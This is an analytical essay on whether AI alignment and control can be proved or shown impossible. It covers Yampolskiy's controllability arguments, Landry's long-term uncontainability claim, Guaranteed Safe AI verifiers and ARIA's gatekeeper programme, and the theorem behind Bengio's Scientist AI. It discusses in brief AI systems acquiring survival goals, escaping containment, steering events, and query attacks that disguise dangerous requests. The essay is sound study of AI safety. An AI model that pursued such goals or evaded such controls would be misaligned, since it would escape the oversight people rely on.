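An aligned system could exist without anyone knowing how to build it, and people could build one by luck without recognising it. A theorem against one claim may therefore not refute the others. Rice's theorem rules out a method of recognition that works for every program. But it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, so anyone who uses it to argue that alignment is undecidable must accept that aligned programs exist. The hardness results for neural networks also limit recognition. Löb's theorem limits persistence, though only for a system that must prove its successors safe. The theorems about inferring preferences and about proxy rewards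 rule out certain methods of construction. To rule out existence, a theorem must show that no possible behaviour meets the specification, as Arrow's theorem does for one set of conditions on collective choice.

### Does an aligned system exist?

One argument that a best possible system exists assumes very little about AI. Over a limited period, a system with finitely many sensors and controls can receive only finitely many sequences of inputs, and it can respond to each in only finitely many ways. A table could in principle list a response to every sequence. There are finitely many such tables, so if we can rank their results, at least one does as well as any other. A program could look up its responses in that table, and no system with the same sensors and controls would do better.

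This argument gives no way to fill in the table or check it, and the table has about 10³⁰¹ rows if the system reads a single message of 1,000 bits. Even the best table might be bad, because every available response to some input could do harm. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case by assuming that its judge accepts at least one output for every input.

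Members of an online forum who debated the argument disagreed largely about definitions. One objected that the best table might not be a superintelligence. The argument's proponent replied that any program that achieves the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence. But people who suspect that superintelligence always ends in disaster mean something else by the word, such as a system that far outperforms humanity at everything. They might expect the best table to describe a much less capable machine.

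Another participant first objected that a superintelligence would explore and modify itself, which the argument ignored, but later agreed that an aligned one is probably possible. The reasoning was that a system better than people at everything should also be better at holding back, so it could at least avoid making things notably worse. This is only a negative guarantee, which a machine that switches itself off would also meet. The two sides came closer because "aligned" now meant much less than "achieves the best outcome".

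Other definitions are so strict that nothing can satisfy them. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that no advanced AI can be both completely safe and completely under human control, and distinguishes four kinds of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would benefit them.

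Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. If a passenger orders a self-driving car to disobey, the car violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no system can follow every order, but no human can either, and a car that ignores the order and stays in its lane endangers nobody. Designers can make an exception for self-contradictory orders.

Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is less formal. He argues that an AI that did what humanity would want if we were wiser would serve the values of some improved humanity instead of ours, so we would be neither safe nor in control. He assumes that any difference in values makes us unsafe, which is one of the main points in dispute. He gives no separate proof for the two intermediate kinds of control. He describes them as trade-offs between safety and control, and accepts that a system balancing the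 two could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk.

The proof targets 100% certainty because Yampolskiy holds that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is possible. By that standard, a design that cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 0.1% has failed. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider also sets a very strict standard, defining complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. But safety doesn't generally require full predictability. For example, programmers can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but they can prove that it never makes an illegal one.

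A more practical conflict arises when an AI is supposed to help honest users and refuse dishonest ones. Großmann cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues (2026), in which an AI that can't tell the two apart can't fully help the honest user without also helping the dishonest one. Training can't solve this as long as the two look identical. Developers have to give the AI some way to tell them apart, or accept less help or more misuse.

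### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy also argues that safety researchers have the burden of proof, because they assume that people can control highly capable AI and nobody has shown this rigorously. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, objects to calling the problem impossible so early. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he points out that "friendly AI is impossible" is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also notes that "impossible" can mean either that someone has proved the impossibility from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that", and he has only used the word in the second sense.

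Yudkowsky is one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and in 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, quotes him as saying that the list is about what people are not on course to solve in time and on the first critical try, not about what is impossible in principle. He has said that with 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances.

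Yampolskiy found no rigorous argument from those who call control impossible either, so the lack of proof counts equally against both sides. The burden of proof depends more on what someone wants to do. It is reasonable to ask a company that wants to release a dangerous system to show that it is safe. A researcher looking for a solution only needs a fair chance of finding one, and may learn something by failing. Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, thinks that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, and that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would make it easier to agree not to build such systems.

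Yampolskiy studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could also control simpler systems. But even if nobody can control the hardest case, some simpler systems may still be controllable, and Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. The reply is that advancing technology will eventually force us to face the hardest case. That is a prediction about what people will choose to build, which no theorem about computation can establish.

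Yampolskiy quotes a purported theorem that the "global control problem" has no solution. Even if someone proves an AI program safe, someone else can copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result. Melo and colleagues note that their method for making a program provably aligned can also make one provably misaligned. One safe design doesn't make every other system safe, but whether anyone distributes an unsafe copy depends on who has access to the program and what others do to prevent it.

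### Alignment in open-ended use

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is unsolvable when defined precisely, and that solving it might not prevent the harm.

The argument for the second claim supports only the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended use, since a system may be aligned even if nobody can guarantee it. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, but replies that a general guarantee must also cover rare and difficult cases. That is true, but a developer who wants a guarantee for a single system can choose a design that avoids the hardest cases, as with the undecidability theorems.

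The first claim is strongest against people who judge alignment by results. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, it would have done what its users wanted. But if transformers later caused great harm, anyone who judges by eventual consequences would have to call that AI misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, which any guarantee requires anyway.

A fixed target can become outdated, though, and AI may help change what people value. If people who talk to AI systems every day gradually accept that these systems should act more independently, a system that keeps the old values may no longer do what they want, while one that follows the new values is partly following preferences that AI helped create. Anyone who claims that a system stays aligned therefore has to state which values they mean.

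The third claim is about what happens after alignment succeeds, so it isn't an argument that alignment is unsolvable. Großmann reports an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. Großmann acknowledges that neither this study nor similar ones establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

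The underlying problem can arise even when every component meets its specification. Suppose a pipe can carry 10 litres of gas a second, and each of two valves provably lets through at most 8. Both valves work as specified, but together they can overload the pipe. The designers could prevent this by working from the pipe's capacity and limiting each valve to 5 litres a second. Deriving such limits for a society is much harder, because nobody knows everything the society can bear.

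### Can a system stay aligned indefinitely?

Ellen presents an argument by researcher Forrest Landry that no method of control can keep an artificial general intelligence safe in the long run. Ellen defines artificial general intelligence as machinery that learns and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people.

The first step in the argument is that control requires a feedback loop. The system has to detect its effects on the world, model its surroundings, simulate what will happen, compare the results with a safety standard, and correct whatever falls short. Each part of the loop is imperfect, because sensors miss things, models leave things out, and chaotic processes can turn a tiny error into a large one. Some effects will therefore escape control.

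The second step is a kind of natural selection, which Ellen calls "substrate-needs convergence". Parts wear out and the machinery has to replace them. If a version of a part happens to affect the world in ways that get it copied more, it becomes more common, whatever goals the designers gave the AI. Machines and people need different conditions. Making silicon chips, for instance, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C. Over time, the machinery would reshape the planet towards the conditions it needs, and people would die out. Ellen adds that a system which removes harmful versions favours those it can't detect. Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that the whole process would take less than 500 years.

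Ellen accepts that control is always incomplete, and says the question is whether we can have more control than we need. The essay gives many reasons to think that possible control is limited, but no estimate of how much is needed. The valve program can't track individual gas molecules, yet it protects the pipe because only the pressure matters. Keeping a planet habitable is much harder, but the fact that most effects can't be controlled doesn't show that the dangerous ones can't be.

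One commenter objected that extinction isn't logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system or live in symbiosis with us. In another discussion of *The Control Problem*, a commenter argued that a powerful aligned agent would steer events deliberately instead of leaving them to selection. Ellen replied that this assumes the very ability in dispute. Both sides assume an answer to the empirical question of whether correction can keep up with selection. The human body suggests that it can for a while, since the body usually suppresses cancers for decades even though selection favours cells that multiply out of control.

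The time horizon also matters. Ellen writes that "long term" means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each century. Over infinite time, a catastrophe is certain, but over five centuries the chance is about 5%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never exceeds 2%, even over infinite time. Persistence is therefore possible in principle if the risk falls fast enough, but this arithmetic doesn't show that the risk could fall that fast in any real system.

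### What an impossibility proof would need

Ellen compares safe AI to problems that turned out to be impossible. One was to build a database, spread over several computers, that always responds and always gives consistent answers, even when the network between them fails. The proof is short. Suppose two computers each hold a copy of a bank balance and the link between them breaks. A customer withdraws money at the first computer, and someone asks the second for the balance. The second computer must either give the old balance, which is wrong, or fail to answer. The theorem is useful because it covers properties that engineers want, and its premise, that links can fail, is true. Engineers still build databases that run on several computers, but they decide which property to give up when a link breaks.

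A comparable theorem about AI would need a definition of alignment that most parties accept. The definition must not count a harmless failure to obey a paradoxical order as misalignment, or count a machine that does nothing as a success. It might require that a system do some specified useful work for a century with at most a 1% chance of causing a billion deaths. Yudkowsky set out a similar target in a 2006 passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Yudkowsky wrote that an impossibility proof would have to show that no AI can keep its decision-making knowably stable, with a low total chance of failure, through many rounds of self-modification. It would also have to show that nobody can knowably tie an AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intend. Proving this is much harder than proving that failure is possible.

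The premises would also have to be true of systems that people would build. A theorem about a verifier for all programs doesn't meet this condition, because developers can restrict the programs they use. Landry's argument is at least about physical machines, but its premise that selection will overpower every correction needs evidence.

Ellen's essay leaves out the formal reasoning. Ellen also leads a project, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, which acknowledges that nobody has yet proved the claim in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises and aims to construct such a proof. The reading list for the June 2025 *Limits to Control Workshop* still described a paper on control limits by Anders Sandberg and colleagues as forthcoming.

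## What is a proof worth when it rests on a model of the world?

A proof that rests on a model of the world is worth as much as the evidence that the model includes everything that matters. Engineers can gather good evidence of this for a computer chip or a gas valve. Nobody has such evidence for the human body, or for what people will do with a chatbot's advice, so critics doubt that proofs can protect us from the most dangerous uses of AI.

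### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes correct in the limit.

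Under their definition, the specification should also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should also cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what can happen.

In the formal version, the world model m takes the current state of the world, s, and an action, a, and returns a set of probability distributions:

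m(s, a) = {P₁, P₂, …}.

Each distribution is one possible account of what happens next. The specification ψ scores the AI's policy π from 0 to 1, written ψ(π, m), and the verifier computes or estimates this score. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For the gas valve, ψ could be the probability that the pipe bursts this year, and the permitted range could be below 1 in 5,000.

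The model returns a set of distributions because designers often don't know the odds. Suppose a neighbouring plant will install one of two pumps. With the first, the probability of a burst is 1 in 10,000, and with the second it is 1 in 1,000. To use a single distribution, the designers would have to guess how likely each pump is. If the model includes both distributions, they don't have to guess, but the verifier has to use 1 in 1,000, and the valve fails the test. Designers can treat people the same way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover every case.

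The verifier can check each proposed action before it is carried out, so the AI itself may be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
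| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher on its verifier scale, where we know after a finite time how much the verifier has left unchecked. But a strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model. At level 1 on the paper's separate scale for world models, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and even a flawless proof about that simulator may not hold in the real world.

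Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to write much of the world model for complicated environments, or to learn it from data. Learning it works only if the candidate models include a good enough description of the world, an assumption known as realizability.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), writing that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They proposed hardware that runs only programs with a proof that they obey its rules, and argued that this could stop an AI from lying, escaping or inventing bioweapons. The quoted claim holds only within the model used in the proof. Real hardware can do things that the model rules out, as row-hammer attacks show for the usual models of computer memory.

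### A machine that never makes dangerous DNA

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA molecules from a sequence that someone enters. Omohundro says that many suppliers sell these machines for a few thousand dollars, with no control over what the machines make. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Elsewhere they suggest a narrower guarantee, that a machine provably can't make certain pathogens.

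Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove that its machine never makes a dangerous sequence. The proof would need all of the following:

| Requirement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The control program orders a sequence only if the sequence passes a check | Mathematics |
| Nobody can forge the digital signature that marks a sequence as approved | Mathematics, plus an unproved assumption that some problems are hard to compute |
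| The chip runs the program correctly | Mathematics for the design, measurement for the actual chip |
| The chemistry produces the sequence that the program ordered | Measurement |
| The machine matches its design, and nobody has altered it | Measurement and human conduct |
| Every sequence that passes the check is harmless | Biology |
| Customers won't join harmless pieces into a harmful whole | Biology and human conduct |
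| The people who approve sequences don't make mistakes or take bribes | Human conduct |

A narrower specification requires fewer assumptions about the world. If it requires only that the machine never make a sequence outside an approved list, the proof doesn't depend on any claim about which sequences are harmful. But someone still has to decide which sequences belong on the list.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to world models in general because their advocates still have to show that the model matches the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) tells them that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", and would rather they worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take something like a thousand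 years of progress in microbiology.

Moving a problem can still be useful if it becomes easier to check. A biosafety board can examine a thousand sequences before putting them on a list, but not every sequence someone might order. However, the machine then refuses every sequence the board hasn't considered, including harmless ones a researcher needs. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

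### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal proofs were very unlikely to give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One reason was that biology has no complete set of rules from which to prove anything. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

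Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers have precise models for their fields. This doesn't help much with viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even perfect physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Omohundro's better reply was that the machine could make only sequences that a safety board has signed, so it wouldn't have to predict harm. That answers Dickson's objection, but only by giving up the broader goal of judging any sequence someone submits.

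Dickson also argued that the data are too poor. Even a perfect model of the body would need accurate measurements to start from, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of one human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro answered that a proof doesn't have to trace everything a system does. If a weight bounces on a frictionless spring, its total energy stays constant, so an upper limit on the energy also limits how far it can move. Another participant in the debate doubted that anything as complex as a brain obeys such simple laws. Omohundro accepted that we can't predict intelligent systems in detail, but said we can still put limits on them and prove that they stay within them.

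Dickson's third objection was that a buyer can check that a proof is correct but can't easily check that the machine matches the proof's description and has no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its own cryptographic keys when it senses tampering, along with trustworthy records of how each part was made and maintained. This would leave less to inspect, but someone would still have to check that the sensors work and the records are true. Omohundro also accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and that the aim should be to make failures less likely and less damaging.

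A proof about software can leave out most of a space mission's risk. Dickson described how engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Historically, about half of Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Omohundro's most encouraging example was bridges. Engineers follow precise rules and build bridges that stand for centuries, and a proof checker could confirm that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules. A commenter objected that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said that a proof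 would have to cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers.

It would be hard to write down such a class for everything an AI might damage. We need a model of a program to prove that it does what its owner wants, but to prove that it never harms anything else, we also need a model of everything it might affect. Another commenter pointed out that this includes an undiscovered bug in someone else's database.

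Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good enough world models must be possible, because if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, it must be possible to predict the world well enough to make such plans. This is plausible, but an AI could make those predictions even if no one could extract from it a model that people can read and a verifier can use.

### Models that allow more than can happen

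A safety proof can be sound even if its world model is inexact. The model can be what computer scientists call an over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. If a system is safe in every case the model allows, it is also safe in every real case.

Suppose the valve program now opens the valve only if the reading is 7.5 bar or lower. The sensor is accurate, the program reads it once a second, and the valve responds at once. In reality, the pressure never rises by more than 0.3 bar between readings, so it never exceeds 7.8 bar while the valve is open. The engineers don't know this and have to choose a limit for their model:

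| Largest rise per second in the model | Proved maximum while the valve is open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bar | 7.7 bar | False of the real tank, which can reach 7.8 |
| 0.5 bar | 8.0 bar | True, and enough to protect the pipe |
| 10 bar | 17.5 bar | True, but no use for a pipe that may burst above 8 |

If the tank can't hold more than 15 bar, the bound of 17.5 bar rules nothing out. To protect the pipe under the most cautious model, the engineers would have to lower the program's threshold to −2 bar, and then the valve would never open.

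The looseness also grows with time. If the program left the valve open for a minute without taking a reading, the model with a limit of 0.5 bar per second would allow the pressure to reach 37.5 bar, even if the real pressure hardly changed.

Designers can therefore prove safety over a short period and keep a simpler controller as a backup. In January 2025 Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, described a design in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while the backup could still return the system to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next couple of steps. This works well for the valve, because the backup can close it. It is harder for a car at speed, because the backup must be able to drive.

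Ammann also applied over-approximation to DNA. To prove that a virus can't infect people, we could check whether any of its proteins might help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and we don't need to simulate a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. And it covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison could pass.

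Over-approximating human conduct is harder. If the model allows customers to do anything with the DNA they receive, that includes combining harmless pieces into a dangerous virus, so the verifier may have to reject almost any useful machine. If the model assumes that customers won't do this, the guarantee holds only if they don't.

### A narrower claim and a bet

Responding to critics of Guaranteed Safe AI, Ammann claimed much less for it than Tegmark and Omohundro had. The approach doesn't guarantee 100% safety or cover every risk from AI. It is best suited to fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic processes don't dominate, such as managing power grids and supply chains. Ammann didn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. It also isn't meant for an AI that can discover and exploit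 new physics. The aim is to contain a powerful AI and still get useful work from it, without having to change its goals.

Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the need for guarantees for advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the case for the whole programme, but it doesn't count against a particular guarantee with a clear scope.

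He also said that monitoring a system during use would be pointless if its designers really had a guarantee. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check the conditions. If the pressure in the tank rises by 0.6 bar in a second, the model, which assumed a maximum of 0.5, is wrong, and the operators know they can no longer rely on the proof.

The two sides have a public bet on whether the approach can work for a physical object. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, proposed designing a mechanical lock that can be proven unpickable. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that this would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a public, verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys, and someone has made at least three locks that match it. If those locks exist, Goldhaber wins as long as experts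 have made credible attempts to pick them by the end of 2027 and failed.

Goldhaber has not conceded, but he put his chance of winning below 10% because no relevant project had started in the six months before he wrote. If he loses because nobody made a serious attempt in time, that will be weaker evidence against the approach than if someone had picked a verified lock.

### What ARIA's programme has produced

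The British funding agency ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed using advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and put more into modelling and verification tools that any advanced AI could use. Ammann, who has since replaced davidad as programme director, says the change moved £18 million to the tools. General AI systems had improved faster than the programme expected. An international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making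 society more resilient.

ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

By mid-2026 the toolkit was still being developed. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of how those chains operate, and identified promising uses for AI. This was useful preparation for a guarantee, but the team did not yet have an AI running a supply chain under one.

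Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because people designed the programs and chips that the world model has to describe. Success there would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid or a hospital well enough. Ammann's plan still includes both as later applications, but the programme ends in 2027.

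## What does the Scientist AI argument guarantee, and what does it leave out?

The Scientist AI argument guarantees that training is unlikely to produce an AI with a hidden tendency towards a specified harm, provided that such AIs are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favour them too strongly. Nobody has measured how rare they are or how strongly training favours them, so the argument doesn't yet give a probability for any real system. Its authors state that it doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or any agent that someone builds around the AI.

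In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Yoshua Bengio of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, Richardson and colleagues trace the danger of advanced AI to goals that nobody chose. They argue that language models can acquire such goals by imitating people, who want things such as survival, and from rewards for answers that people approve of. Their proposed design, Scientist AI, avoids both kinds of training. It answers questions with probabilities, much as a weather model does, and is meant to have no preference about what happens next.

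### How the design works

Suppose an engineer writes in an email that a tank's pressure sensor is accurate. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like it. The training data for Scientist AI would instead record that this engineer made this claim on this date, which is true even if the sensor is broken. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts. Bengio and colleagues call all other records "communication acts".

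To explain the email, the system must consider "the sensor is accurate" as one possible reason and give that statement a probability. Another possible reason is that the engineer never checked. Users can then ask whether the sensor is accurate, not just what an engineer would say about it.

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior. To compute a posterior, we give each hypothesis a starting probability (the prior), multiply it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose we think it equally likely that the sensor works and that it is stuck at 6 bar. If the sensor then shows 6 bar five times in a row, which a working sensor would do with probability 1/32, the posterior probability that it is stuck is 32/33, or about 97%. Scientist AI would do this for hypotheses about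 the whole world. Nobody can compute that exactly, so the Predictor, Q, only approximates the true posterior, P.

Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Developers who rewarded the AI for this might teach it to steer events. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the worse example of an AI that makes the world easier to predict by getting everyone killed. Scientist AI's developers would therefore train it on a fixed set of past records, and they could not choose between versions by how well each did after release. The Predictor would still learn to forecast the effects of its answers.

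Bengio and colleagues also formalize this rule as "consequence invariance", which roughly requires that training not change if we swap futures that are equally likely under the prior. Their example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time, with the Predictor's forecasts influencing the direction. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't push the number towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It can still push the number towards 0, because swapping left and right doesn't move 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that outsiders would find it difficult to test whether training meets the formal requirement.

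The last component is a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. (The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.) If an answer raises the chance of an explosion from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the odds double and the log-odds rise by about 0.69. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is false if the answer is a warning that a tank is about to burst.

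The guardrail relies on the same Predictor that produces the answers. If that Predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail could therefore let its dangerous answers through. The main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

### The main theorem

Given a harmful event H and a limit on acceptable risk, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than that limit, compared with never answering. The rise in log-odds is measured under the posterior P, not in the real world.

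Now sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from P. The theorem uses two numbers:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when the networks have random initial settings.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

At every step of training,

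probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof starts with the dangerous fraction of networks in each band, which is at most R_shell before training. Training can multiply that fraction by at most C_bad, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell in any band. Training also moves networks between bands, but the dangerous fraction across all bands can't exceed the highest fraction in any one band.

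If R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10³, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

The theorem alone guarantees little. Suppose exactly one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band. Then C_bad = 10⁹ is a valid limit for any training process, even one designed to produce dangerous Predictors, because no fraction can exceed 100%. The case for safety therefore rests on the assumption that C_bad is far smaller than 10⁹. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once the reader grants a limit on C_bad.

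### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, Scientist AI acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users, making 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them make all 10,000.

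They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A real network's errors would probably be far from independent. A Predictor that underestimates how much flattery can harm people might make the same error with every user. If 1% of the Predictors in some band made this error, R_shell and the bound would both be at least 1%.

The paper states that dangerous Predictors must be rare at every level of accuracy. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any accuracy band, including the bands of very accurate Predictors, which model the world well enough to cause harm. In the interview, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. A typical one is harmless because it can't do anything, but that doesn't show that dangerous Predictors are rare among the accurate ones.

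Even if dangerous Predictors are rare, training may also still find one. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared them to winning strategies in the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good, a random player makes 100 good moves in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs still learn to play such sequences because their developers reward them for winning.

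### Does training find them?

The main reason to expect a small C_bad is that nothing in Scientist AI's training rewards harm. Two Predictors in the same band are about equally close to P, so training would favour a dangerous one over a safe one only if danger happened to correlate with something else that affects training, such as the shape of the loss function nearby.

Such correlations could arise because training tends to favour some equally accurate networks over others, often the simpler ones. If a network that pursues a goal were simpler than others with the same accuracy, training could favour it without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues don't rule out accidental correlations, but they expect them to be weak compared with the rarity of dangerous Predictors.

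An appendix makes this comparison precise. For each band, it gives the bound

dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K + I + log N − dΨ).

Here dΨ measures how rare the harmful patterns of error are, N is the number of such patterns, I measures how much the initial settings favour them, and K measures how well the information available during training predicts danger. If dΨ is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the bound is about 10⁻³⁹¹. If the other terms add up to 1,000, the bound is 1.

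Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be much larger than the other terms because d, roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, is astronomical. The other terms should depend mainly on the much smaller number of errors the harm requires. But Ψ can become very small if harmful errors barely affect the training loss. This is one reason it matters that they require training to include a minimum share of questions about the harm.

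They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice, but propose tests. Researchers could train many Predictors independently and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. They could also check whether gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust a network) predict which Predictors are dangerous. Such tests can show that one of the constants is too large, but not that both are small. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, researchers would have to sample three billion random Predictors from a band and find none dangerous to support the claim that at most a 10⁻⁹ fraction of that band is dangerous. Random networks are also almost never accurate, so researchers would need special sampling methods to find any in the bands that matter most.

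Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result that doesn't involve it. As computation increases, Q approaches P, and using Q behind the guardrail becomes as safe as using P, but this is guaranteed only in the limit.

Both arguments hold only if P itself is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail's rule doesn't ensure this, because it applies to each answer separately. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say designers must check or assume that this won't happen.

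### What the authors leave out

The theorem is a negative guarantee about one source of harm, the Predictor's own hidden tendencies. Bengio and colleagues include a scope statement that excludes all of the following:

| Left out | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest, uncoordinated mistakes | The data include few cases of a rare fault, so the Predictor misjudges one repair |
| Misuse | Someone uses accurate answers to plan an attack |
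| Hazards that the posterior doesn't recognise | The data contain nothing about a new poison, so P rates it as harmless |
| Manipulated data or priors | Someone selects the training records so that P itself leads to harm |
| Attacks through queries | A user searches for a wording that makes a dangerous request look safe |
| Agents built on top | A program asks which action would best achieve a goal, and then takes it |
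| Several Predictors together | Two Predictors each approve a release of gas, but the shared pipe can't carry both |

The most serious gap is hazards to which P assigns too low a probability, because the theorem uses P to define danger. Suppose a repair has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, but the chance under P is one in a million. A Predictor that matches P will approve the repair and still count as safe under the theorem. P is the world model here, so the guarantee has the same weakness as the proofs in the previous section.

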